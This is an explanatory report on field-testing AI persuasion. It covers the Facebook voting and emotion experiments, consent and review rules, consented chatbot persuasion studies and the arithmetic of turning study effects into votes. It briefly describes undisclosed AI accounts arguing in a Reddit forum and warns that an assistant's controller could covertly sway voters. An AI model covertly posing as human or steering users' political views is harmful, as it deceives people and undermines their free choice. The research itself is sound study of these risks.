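# Field testing the social abilities of AI: lessons from large experiments on platform users

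## What a platform experiment is and why AI raises the question again

A platform experiment is a randomized experiment that an online service runs on its own users, either alone or with outside researchers. It is one kind of field experiment, a randomized experiment on people in their ordinary surroundings who are doing what they would have done anyway. Large services routinely run platform experiments, for example to increase engagement or advertising revenue. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that the services rarely disclose them. A few became public because the researchers involved published the results.

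AI developers and researchers now face a choice that social media companies faced earlier. They can pay volunteers to talk to a chatbot and then ask whether it changed their minds. If they want to know what the chatbot does to people outside a paid study, somebody has to run the test on people who are using it for their own reasons. The main events so far are these:

- 2010: Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, tested a get-out-the-vote message on US Facebook users on the day of the congressional elections.
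- 2012: For a week in January, Facebook filtered some emotional posts out of users' news feeds to see whether the mood of their own posts would change.
- 2014: The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published that experiment in June, and a month later its editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, questioned whether Facebook had respected the principles of consent and opting out.
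- 2018: HHS, the US health department, and 16 other federal bodies fixed January 2019 as the general compliance date for the revised Common Rule, the regulation that protects people in federally supported research.
- 2024–25: Researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, and met accusations of unethical conduct.

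### How the experiments work

A randomized experiment assigns people to groups by chance. The treatment group receives the thing being studied, and the control group does not. In 2010, Facebook randomly divided about 61 million adults into three groups. Just over 60 million saw a reminder to vote that included the faces of friends who had already reported voting, 611,044 saw the reminder without faces, and 613,096 saw no reminder. Because the assignment was random, the groups should match on average in age, politics and everything else, so a later difference in turnout too large to be due to chance must come from the message.

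An A/B test is the same method used commercially. A company shows one version of a product to some users and another version to the rest, usually without telling them, and compares the results. Such tests are hard to separate from research. The researchers who ran the 2012 emotion experiment presented it as one of the tests Facebook uses to continually adjust its feed, in this case to find out whether emotional posts are more engaging. They then used the same week of data as scientific evidence on how emotions spread.

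People assigned to a treatment may never encounter it. The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned, whether or not the person noticed or used the treatment. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, estimated this effect when they repeated the voting experiment in the 2012 presidential election. They matched about 15.1 million users to public voting records, but only about 10.2 million of these had logged in on Election Day. The researchers included everyone in the analysis because some people in the treatment group had logged in after Facebook sent a notification to their phones, so the treatment group members who logged in no longer resembled those in the control group, who had logged in unprompted. Including everyone gave an estimate of 0.24 percentage points, though this made the estimate smaller and noisier. Dividing by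 the share of the treatment group who logged in raised it to 0.35.

A treatment can also affect people other than the person who receives it, such as that person's friends. This is called spillover. In 2010 the close friends of people who saw the message with faces became slightly more likely to vote, and Bond and colleagues attributed more additional votes to this spillover than to the message's direct effect. Spillover also complicates the analysis, because a control user whose friends all saw the message is not really untreated. A simple comparison of the two groups will then tend to understate the message's effect.

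Ecological validity is how closely a study's setting, task and participants match the situation its conclusion is about. For example, a questionnaire might show people a post with a misinformation warning and ask how likely they would be to share it. The respondents are not scrolling through their own feeds, their friends are not watching, and they report what they intend to do, while the researcher wants to know what they would actually do. They may also differ from the platform's usual users.

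### Consent and review

Informed consent is agreement to take part, given beforehand by someone who knows what the study involves and is free to refuse. The Common Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), normally requires researchers to tell people that they are joining a study, what it is for, how long it lasts, what risks are foreseeable, and that they may leave at any time without penalty. The published account of the emotion experiment treated users as having given informed consent when they accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy on opening their accounts. *Emotional Contagion*, in the social research textbook Bit by Bit, names two main causes of the outrage: the lack of meaningful outside review and the lack of any consent beyond those standard terms. The 2010 voting experiment also lacked such consent, and National Geographic's *A 61-million-person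 experiment on Facebook* described all its participants as unwitting.

In US law, the body that does this kind of review is called an institutional review board, or IRB. The Code of Federal Regulations requires it to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. A board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. Facebook's two experiments of 2012 show that review can depend heavily on who is considered to have run the study. The University of California, San Diego's board reviewed and approved the design of the voting experiment. Cornell University's board decided that the emotion experiment was outside its remit because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes, although the published paper had Cornell authors. Verma pointed out that Facebook, as a private company, was not required to follow the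 Common Rule.

A board may also grant a waiver of consent, which allows researchers to run a study without informed consent if it meets set conditions. One provision of the Common Rule covers studies of public benefit programs that state or local officials run or approve. For example, a state could ask a board to let it compare two procedures for claiming a benefit without seeking each claimant's consent. A separate, general provision covers other research.

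Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what researchers did to them and why. Condom-Tibau and colleagues sketch a study of warning labels on the social network Bluesky. When a participant reposts misinformation, the software only simulates the repost, so nobody else receives it. When the study ends, the researchers explain its purpose and any deception, and say what will happen to the data.

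### What AI changes

An AI system's social capabilities are its abilities to persuade, comfort, negotiate with or otherwise influence people. Researchers can field-test them in two quite different ways.

They can measure influence by randomly varying some feature of the system and checking whether the people who talk to it come to believe, feel or do something different. Or they can release an agent, an AI system that takes actions by itself, and watch how it deals with the people it meets. An agent that haggles over second-hand furniture, for example, messages sellers who never chose to use it or enrolled in a study. Such people are bystanders to the test. An agent whose account joins a human community without disclosure that it is AI is a covert AI participant. Some studies combine measurement and release. Condom-Tibau and colleagues cite a 2026 field experiment that used Reddit's built-in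 award system to compare how much artificial agents and human peers influence people.

The old questions about consent and review still apply, but they are harder to answer for AI assistants. The Facebook reminder of 2010 was a short text that a review board could have read in full beforehand. A chatbot writes a new reply for each user and responds to that user's objections, so a board can inspect instructions and samples but not the actual replies in advance. Researchers outside the company can see a public post and count its likes, but they cannot see what an assistant told a user in a private conversation. Condom-Tibau and colleagues find a similar imbalance on social media, where platforms have extensive means to test and optimize while independent researchers have many questions and few ways to answer them. The gap is probably wider with AI assistants, since the company controls the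 system and holds the conversations.

### The ballot-measure example

Suppose some users of an AI company's general-purpose assistant ask it about a ballot measure, a proposed law that citizens vote on directly. The company wants to know whether the assistant's answers change how those users vote. Even a small effect could matter, since, as Bond and colleagues recalled, 537 votes decided Florida, and with it the US presidency, in 2000.

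The company first has to decide what to compare. If the control group got only a link to the official voter guide and the treatment group got the assistant's usual answer, the experiment would show the effect of having the assistant answer at all. Comparing two versions of the assistant would show only how their effects differ, so the company could miss an influence on voters that both versions share.

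Another problem is dilution by users who never ask about the measure. Suppose the company randomly assigns a million users, 5 percent of them ask about the measure, and the treatment changes the vote of 2 in every 100 who ask. The intent-to-treat effect over all assigned users is then 0.05 × 2, or 0.1 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from random variation. The company can avoid most of this dilution by assigning each user only when they ask the question.

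The outcome is harder to measure than it was for Facebook. Public records in the United States show whether a person voted but not which way, so the company would have to ask its users, and some would not answer truthfully or at all. Consent and debriefing also conflict with the purpose of the test. If users have just read that the company is studying whether its assistant sways votes, they may read the answer more warily than usual. Telling them after election day avoids this problem, but by then they can no longer reconsider their votes.

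### Six ways to run the test

Condom-Tibau and colleagues compare seven ways of experimenting on social media. One of them, simulation, replaces users with software, so it cannot show what actual voters do. The other six have rough counterparts in the ballot-measure case, although the paper covers only social media and an assistant is not a social network. The table combines these counterparts with the paper's judgments.

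| Approach | A version for the ballot measure | Realism | Control | Consent and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Respondents read a saved answer and state how they would vote | Low | High | High |
| Controlled environment | Recruits question the assistant on a website that researchers built | Limited, but better than a survey | High | High |
| In situ on a closed platform | Outsiders post the assistant's answers in an existing forum, using ordinary accounts | High | Low | Low |
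| Client-side | Volunteers install a browser extension that alters the answers they see | In between | Low | In between; depends partly on the platform |
| Platform-run | The company gives randomly chosen users a different version | High | High | Limited; users usually do not know |
| Open-platform | Users of an open network opt in to a modified app that includes the assistant | High | Medium | Comparatively strong |

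In the table, realism means ecological validity, and control means the researchers' ability to change the relevant part of the system and make sure that the right people receive the change. The last column scores what the paper calls "compliance", which covers consent, data protection law, harm, and the platform's own terms of use. The five authors assigned scores of low, medium or high by discussion, so the scores are expert judgments about typical cases, not measurements. They judged from the experimenter's side and left participants' welfare out of scope, so an approach can score well and still treat participants badly.

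Surveys and controlled environments do well on consent because researchers have to recruit every participant, and can explain the study and ask for consent during recruitment. But recruiting people also makes the setting artificial, since a person who agrees to discuss a ballot measure for payment may have had no previous interest in it.

In situ experiments avoid the artificial setting by relying only on actions open to any account holder, such as posting, replying or buying advertisements. Often neither the platform nor the people affected know that a study is under way. Researchers have little control because they cannot decide who sees their posts. The method also fits the ballot measure case imperfectly, because someone who comes across an AI-written comment in a forum has not asked an assistant for advice and may react differently.

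A browser extension works on the real service and with willing participants, but it can change only what appears on the screen, not how the company's model produces its answers. It could, for example, hide a paragraph of the assistant's answer or add a warning. The people who agree to install it are also unlikely to be typical users.

Open-platform experiments depend on networks like Bluesky that let outsiders replace parts of the service, such as the app or the program that ranks posts. Users have to choose the modified part, and researchers can ask for consent at that point. Requiring users to opt in also limits the number of participants, and building the software takes considerable skill. Outside researchers could test their own assistant this way, but they couldn't test a company's closed product unless the company opened it up.

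A platform-run test is the obvious choice for the company itself, because it is the only design that scores high on both realism and control. Its weakness is consent. Condom-Tibau and colleagues mark these experiments down because platforms typically run them without notifying anyone, although nothing technical stops a company from asking. Their comparison leaves out hybrid designs, such as a company inviting users to join a test inside the ordinary app. Such a test would lose some realism, since the users who accept may differ from those who decline and would know that they are being studied. The company could partly check how much realism is lost by comparing what the two groups had asked the assistant before the invitation, provided that it may use those records.

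## Deciding whether a field test is needed: what consented studies of AI persuasion show and miss

An AI company that wants to know whether its assistant sways voters can start with existing studies, in which researchers tested chatbots on tens of thousands of paid volunteers who gave informed consent. A field test on the company's own users is worth considering only for what these studies, or better versions of them, cannot show.

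### How far chatbots move opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports the largest of these studies, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. People in the treatment group discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 large language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a set position. After the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, they rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o raised agreement by 11.8 points.

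The conversation itself seems to matter, since talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

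Opinions about famous politicians are harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election to rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale. Each participant then chatted for about six minutes with an AI that argued for one of the two. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, according to Science in Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that these shifts seldom changed how people planned to vote. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections, the shifts were around 10 points.

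Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely resembles the ballot-measure example, in which 501 people in Massachusetts chatted with an AI about a state ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Support moved by about 10 to 23 points depending on the subgroup, according to a referee's summary in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025). Many voters had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump, which would help explain the difference. The referee also warned that some of the groups were small (one analysis had only 99 strong opponents), so the size of the shift is uncertain.

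*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people. Its 6,923 participants exchanged text messages with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them made no significant difference. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters did, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

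If the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it gives, it depends on people reading a lot of text. The AI's replies averaged 294 words when unconstrained. A paid participant has a reason to read all of that, but someone who asks an assistant a quick question may read only the first two sentences.

### Petitions, donations and the choice of outcome

Most of these experiments measured opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, also gave 14,779 UK adults the chance to sign a petition from a real campaign group. They assigned each participant one petition at random, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of mother pigs. Participants first rated their support for the petition and the group behind it. Most then talked to a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing this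 aim. A control group talked to a model about a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics. Afterwards everyone rated their support again and could choose to sign. Signing meant entering a name and email address on the petition site and agreeing to receive updates from the campaign group, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step. They debriefed all participants at the end.

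In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants in September 2025, the conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. It also raised the average donation to the campaign group by 8 pence, out of a study bonus of between 50 pence and £4. Participants could raise money for the campaign group too, and treated participants were 11.3 points more likely to leave that money with it instead of switching it to another charity. They also clicked slightly more in a dull task that earned money for the campaign group, though this result disappeared when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

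The second experiment, in March 2026, produced 9,950 responses and tested eight persuasion strategies. These included supplying facts about the issue, stirring emotions, helping the person plan when and how to act, and drawing out a series of small commitments. The last strategy let the model combine all the others freely. On average, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points.

The researchers then checked whether the chatbots that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. They compared each version's effect on support for the petition with its effect on signing. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation was 0.05, where 1 would mean the two effects rose together perfectly and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable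 from zero.

These correlations rest on few data points. Standard 95 percent confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and from about −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so neither result excludes a moderate relationship. Comparing the strategies directly is more convincing. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support for a petition but the worst of the eight for getting people to sign it. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the combined strategy.

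Hackenburg and colleagues suggest an explanation from political science, which distinguishes persuading opponents from mobilizing supporters. In an exploratory analysis, they found that attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Facts may help persuade non-supporters, while supporters already agree and need prompting to act.

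A badly chosen outcome can therefore mislead a company as much as an artificial setting can. Suppose the company wants to know which of two versions of its assistant has more influence on the ballot measure. If it compares users' opinions afterwards, it could pick the wrong version. Running the comparison on the live service would not help, because the company would still be measuring opinions. An assistant could even change the result without changing any opinions, by getting more supporters of one side to vote.

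The choice of participants can also hide mobilization. In the second experiment of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), every chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. This is a sensible way to study conversion, but it cannot reveal mobilization because no participant heard arguments for their own side.

Signing a petition is still much easier than voting. It takes a minute, and the participants did it immediately after the conversation, with the form in front of them. A voter may have to act weeks later and travel to a polling station. The petition experiments show that a consented study can measure real actions, but they don't show how large the effect on a more demanding action would be.

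### Gaps that a better consented study can close

Whether a study measures attitudes or actions therefore depends partly on its design. Researchers can offer participants a real choice, as they did with the petitions, or ask permission to look up whether participants voted.

Researchers can also measure decay without a field test, by contacting the same people again. Results for the first weeks are fairly consistent. Hackenburg and colleagues found 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect still present after a month, and about 34 percent of the effect in the US election experiment remained after 41 days. The loss is greater later. The researchers who had compared AI with experts contacted their participants again in September 2026, mostly about ten months after the conversations, and found that the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

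Effects on people's actions may fade faster. In one of the expert experiments, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. But a person who uses an assistant every day might have the same discussion many times, and nobody yet knows whether repetition sustains the effect. Researchers could find out by paying a panel of volunteers to come back every week.

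Consented studies can also reproduce some of the competing messages in a campaign. Voters hear from both sides, while most participants in these studies heard from one chatbot. Researchers could add a second chatbot that argues the opposite case, or show campaign advertisements between the conversation and the final questions. Lin and colleagues ran their US experiment during a presidential campaign, so the effect that remained at follow-up had lasted despite some competing messages. It is harder to reproduce what people would do without the assistant. A voter might read the official guide, ask a neighbour or do nothing, and a paid study has to choose one of these for its control group. In a field test, the control group can do whatever it would have done anyway.

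Another gap, particularly important for an AI company, is that the chatbots in these trials were instructed to persuade, while a general-purpose assistant normally isn't. The published effects are therefore better evidence of what a campaign could do with a chatbot than of how an ordinary answer affects a user. The company can close this gap cheaply by running a consented study with its assistant exactly as the public gets it.

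### Gaps that need people who came on their own

Knowing that they are in a study could make people appear more or less persuadable. Participants in the US, Canadian and Polish experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia cautioned that the effects might not carry over to real politics. Some participants may have been warier than usual, and others may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Wanting to please the researchers probably doesn't explain most of the effect. People who were only being polite would have little reason to hold the new opinion months later, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, and even less reason to sign a petition in their own name.

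Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding a study's exact purpose until the debriefing, but participants will still know they are in a study. Only a field test removes that knowledge, although a company could make users less conscious of being studied by asking for their consent inside the live service some time before the study starts.

A more serious gap is that participants in the three UK studies were paid for their attention, at about £12 an hour in the two most recent. There is some evidence that they weren't just working for the money. In the study of 19 models, participants could leave with their full fee after two turns, and they stayed for seven on average. But they had already agreed to spend time on a survey. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with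 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants, and people who had clicked on an advertisement on Meta's platforms. The Prolific users were more willing to engage with the chatbot or easier to persuade.

Consented studies are least able to show whether people would choose to engage with an AI. A referee of the US election experiment worried that anyone who agrees to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, while a real campaign has to deal with distraction, cynicism and reluctance. A larger sample would not solve this, because everyone in it would still have agreed to talk. The undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit did meet people who had come, for their own reasons, to argue, though a debating forum also attracts an unusual crowd.

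### The price of getting people to listen

Chen and colleagues tried to put a price on this gap. They start from the political scientist John Zaller's account of persuasion, in which a voter has to receive a message before accepting it. Laboratory studies measure acceptance and skip reception. The researchers combine the two steps in a simple ratio:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure ÷ chance that one exposure persuades

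In their first survey experiment, a three-minute video of a teacher and a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers used the 5-point figure for both methods.

For advertising, they assumed that viewers outside a survey would pay much less attention. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a survey effect would remain for a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. The researchers used the lowest answer, which reduced an effect of 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 views. Campaign professionals put the price of such advertisements at $50 per thousand views, so each persuaded voter would cost $100.

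The researchers paid to get people to talk to the chatbot in three ways. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, which produced 55 conversations at $3.68 each, including 5 cents for running the model. Offering people $1 to take part reduced the cost to $2.64 per conversation, and recruiting on Prolific cost $2.39. If each conversation has the full 5-point effect, persuading one voter costs $74, $53 or $48 respectively.

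Chatbots look cheaper than advertising at $100 per persuaded voter because the researchers assumed that 1 percent of the survey effect carries over to ordinary life for advertisements and 100 percent for chatbots. They acknowledge that this may overstate how well chatbots work. If the share for advertisements were 14 percent, the experts' median, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chatbots are cheaper only if their share is roughly 50 to 75 times the share for advertisements. Nobody has measured the share for chatbots, so it is still unknown which is cheaper.

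The results on scale are more reliable. The Meta campaign that offered payment reached 8,253 people, but only 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the same advertisement to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, of whom 5,500 would be persuaded.

Tappin (2025) argues more broadly, in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, that an ordinary message with a huge audience will usually change more minds than a very persuasive one with a typical audience. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The chatbot experiments fit this pattern. The best of the eight petition strategies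 was only about one and a half times as effective as the worst. The gains from newer models are also modest multiples. In an August 2025 experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, four models raised support on the tuition question by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The chatbots clearly outperformed the video, but a campaign could gain more by doubling its audience.

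The exposure argument depends on somebody having to lure voters into a conversation, but many voters already talk to an assistant every day. Chen and colleagues themselves cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six chatbot services in March 2025. An AI company pays nothing extra to attract a user who has come to ask about a ballot measure. If running the model costs 5 cents and the conversation has the same 5-point effect, the cost per persuaded voter is $1.

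An outside campaign can't buy access at that price, so the reply mainly concerns whoever controls the assistant. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that a malicious actor who gained control of a widely used system could exploit people's reliance on it for political advice. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI companies could give one side of a contest an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But someone who uses an assistant daily for recipes and spreadsheets may never mention an election. Persuasion through an assistant in daily use is therefore limited by how many people bring up the measure, and that number can't be inferred from advertising prices.

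### From a study effect to votes

The company can put these pieces together for the ballot measure with one multiplication:

change in the vote = study effect × share exposed × share who engage × share that persists

Here the study effect is the change in the percentage of participants who say they would vote yes. The share exposed is the proportion of voters who use the assistant, and the share who engage is the proportion of those users who ask it about the measure. The share that persists is the fraction of the effect that remains when people vote.

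Suppose 3 million people vote. All values in the table are illustrative. The study effect is set at 6 points, below most published results on policy questions, because the assistant has no instruction to persuade. The last column changes one factor at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Factor | Central value | Low to high | Resulting change in yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study effect | 6 points | 2 to 12 points | 500 to 3,000 |
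| Share exposed | 50% | 30% to 60% | 900 to 1,800 |
| Share who engage | 5% | 0.5% to 20% | 150 to 6,000 |
| Share that persists | One third | 14% to 100% | 630 to 4,500 |

The central values give 6 × 0.5 × 0.05 × ⅓, or 0.05 percentage points, which is 1,500 votes. This is 1/120 of the 6-point headline effect. It could still matter in a very close contest, but most ballot measures aren't that close.

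Three of the factors can be estimated without data from the live service. A consented study of the ordinary assistant measures the study effect, a survey of voters measures the share exposed, and a follow-up with the study's participants measures how quickly the effect fades. The range for persistence goes up to 100 percent because some users will ask on the day they vote, which leaves no time for the effect to fade.

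The share of people who engage can only be measured in the field. A survey could ask people whether they expect to consult an assistant about the measure, but their guesses may be poor, and a paid study starts the conversation for them. This factor has the widest range in the table. The company can estimate it without an experiment by counting in its own usage records how many users ask about the measure, when they ask and how long they continue, though this requires care with people's private conversations.

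The multiplication also assumes that an answer has the same effect on a person who came with a question as on a paid participant. The effect might be much smaller, as the experts expected for advertisements. If only 14 percent of the study effect carried over, the 1,500 votes would become 210, and at 1 percent they would become 15. The effect might also be larger, since people may trust an assistant they have relied on for months more than a chatbot they have just started using in a survey. The company can't estimate the effect from usage records, because people who ask about the measure differ from people who don't. It would have to randomly vary what the assistant tells people who ask on their own.

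It makes sense to first count how many users ask about the measure. If 0.5 percent do, the estimate is 150 changed votes, and even an effect twice as strong as in the study would change only 300. The company could reasonably stop there unless it expects an extremely close vote. If 20 percent ask, the estimate is 6,000 votes with the full study effect and 60 with 1 percent of it, and the company could find out which is closer only by running a field experiment.

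## Measuring a real action: the Facebook voting experiments of 2010 and 2012

A field experiment studies people who are using a platform for their own reasons, but researchers still have to find out what those people did afterwards. In Facebook's two voting experiments, researchers checked public records to see who had voted. The effects were fractions of a percentage point and were hard to measure reliably, even with tens of millions of users.

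### What users saw in 2010

The reminder appeared at the top of the news feed on election day. It had a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, and a counter of the Facebook users who had pressed it. For about 60 million users, it also included as many as six small pictures of friends who had already pressed the button. The two comparison groups had just over 600,000 users each. One saw the reminder without the pictures, and the other saw no reminder.

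The groups were so unequal because Facebook wanted to encourage as many people as possible to vote. James Fowler, who led the study, told National Geographic that the company had posted such reminders in many earlier elections. The researchers only had to add an alternative version and a control group, which together made up 2 percent of users.

Bond and colleagues measured two kinds of clicks as well as turnout. Among users whose reminder showed their friends' faces, 20.04 percent pressed the "I Voted" button, compared with 17.96 percent of those who saw the reminder without faces. The faces also raised the click rate on the polling-place link by 0.26 percentage points. The control group had nothing to click, so the researchers could use clicks only to compare the two reminders.

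The button is a poor measure of voting, because pressing it told a user's friends that the user had voted. Seeing friends' faces may have prompted people who were going to vote anyway to announce it. Also, about 4 percent of the people who said they had voted had not, according to the university's press release, *Social networks boosts election turnout* (2012). Surveys can be much further off. *Using a Probabilistic Model to Assist Merging of Large-scale Administrative Records* (2022) cites a 2012 US election survey in which 78 percent of respondents said they had voted, when actual turnout was 59 percent.

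Showing users the faces of friends who had voted raised presses of the "I Voted" button by 2.08 percentage points, but public records showed that it raised turnout by 0.39 points. A study that relied on the button would have overstated the effect on turnout about fivefold.

### Matching users to voting records

The researchers obtained voting records from 13 states, at up to $1,500 per state, and had to link them to Facebook accounts. Their university's review board had allowed them to match individuals directly, but Facebook asked for a method that better protected its users' privacy. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2013), in *Yahtzee*, describe the procedure they devised, which works in rounds:

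1. The researchers join each registered voter's name and date of birth to a random string of characters, and run the result through a hash function, which turns it into a scrambled code. Facebook does the same with its users, so anyone who is in both sets of data gets the same code in both.
2. The researchers use the codes to sort the registered voters into groups of five, and count how many people in each group voted.
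3. They send Facebook only these counts. Facebook gives each user the count for the group that matches the user's code.
4. Both sides start again with a new random string, which puts people into different groups.

Suppose half of all registered people voted. A user who voted always adds one vote to their own group's count, so their counts average 3 out of 5. The average is 2 for a registered user who didn't vote and 2.5 for a user who isn't in the records. Facebook could learn very little from one round, but after 65 to 125 rounds, depending on the state, it could classify matched users as voters or non-voters with about 95 percent accuracy.

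This technique kept Facebook from being certain whether any one user had voted, but a guess that is right 95 percent of the time still reveals a lot. The claim in the press release, that the technique prevented Facebook from knowing which users had voted, is true only in that limited sense. The harm was probably small, because anyone could look up whether a person had voted in the public records.

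The procedure matched 6,338,882 users, about a tenth of everyone in the experiment. It required the same name and date of birth on Facebook and in the voter records, so it missed people who used nicknames, and it matched young users less often than older ones. Classification errors should have made the effect look slightly smaller, as long as they were equally common in every group. If the researchers misclassified 5 percent of voters and 5 percent of non-voters, a true difference of 0.43 points would appear as 0.39.

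### From percentage points to votes

Users who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than the control group, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.17 points. The reminder without faces had an estimated effect of 0.00 points, with a standard error of 0.28. This difference could mean that people respond to their friends and not to information, or, as National Geographic pointed out, that users simply pay more attention to faces. A fourth group that saw strangers' faces could have shown which explanation was right.

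The researchers then estimated how many votes the reminder had produced across the country. Jones and colleagues set out the method when they repeated the experiment:

extra votes = effect × matched users who were treated ÷ share of voter records obtained

About 6.2 million of the matched users were in the group that saw faces, and the 13 states held about 40 percent of the country's registered voters. The direct effect was therefore 0.0039 × 6.2 million ÷ 0.40, or about 60,000 votes. This calculation assumes that people in the other states responded the same way. It also assumes no effect on users whose records could not be matched, which makes the estimate cautious. National Geographic instead multiplied 0.39 percent by all 61 million users and got 238,000 votes.

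Most of the estimated votes came from spillover. The researchers ranked each user's friends by how often they interacted on Facebook and called the top fifth "close friends". For each close friend who saw the reminder with faces, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Across all of a user's close friends, this added up to about 1.8 points per user, or roughly 280,000 votes. Other friends had no detectable effect on turnout. The total of 340,000 votes was about 0.14 percent of the voting-age population.

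If these figures are right, friends who had seen the reminder influenced a typical user far more than the reminder itself did. Comparing the treatment and control groups misses this influence, because nearly everyone in both groups had friends who saw the reminder.

An earlier experiment makes some spillover plausible. According to *Social networks and voter turnout*, the political scientist David Nickerson found that when a canvasser urged one member of a two-voter household to vote, 60 percent of the effect passed to the other member. The Facebook figures give a similar share, since 0.224 is 57 percent of 0.39. That seems high for a friend on a social network, who may live in another city. However, Facebook users could influence friends without talking to them, because pressing the button could put the user's picture in friends' reminders and a message in their news feeds.

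### Testing for spillover

Ordinary statistical tests assume that people are independent of one another, which friends are not, so Bond and colleagues used a permutation test. They kept the friendship network and everyone's voting record fixed, randomly shuffled which users counted as having seen the reminder, and recalculated the effect per close friend. They repeated this many times to see how large an effect could appear by chance. In 95 percent of the shuffles, the effect fell between −0.181 and 0.174 points. The observed effect of 0.224 points was outside that range, suggesting it was real.

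Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, found a flaw in this test. When the shuffle moves a person from the treatment group to the control group, it leaves that person's vote unchanged, which is correct only if the reminder has no effect on the people who see it. The same study had concluded that it does have an effect. Athey and colleagues calculated that such a test can raise a false alarm as often as 20 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. The distortion was probably much smaller here, because a direct effect of 0.39 points changes very few people's votes.

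Their method avoids the problem. The researcher picks a set of focal users, keeps their assignments fixed, shuffles everyone else's, and looks only at how the focal users voted. If there is no spillover, these users would have voted the same way under every shuffle, so the test is valid whatever the reminder's direct effect.

The definition of a close friend is also a weak point. The researchers called their cutoff arbitrary, but when friendships are ranked by interaction and divided into tenths, it includes exactly the two tenths that showed a visible effect on turnout. If they chose the cutoff based on that pattern, the estimate of 0.224 is probably too high.

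### Whether 61 million users were enough

The number of people needed to detect an effect depends mainly on its size. For two equal groups and a yes-or-no outcome, the standard formula is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people who vote and d is the difference to be detected. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of size d. With turnout at 50 percent and a difference of 0.39 percentage points, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0039², or about 258,000 people per group.

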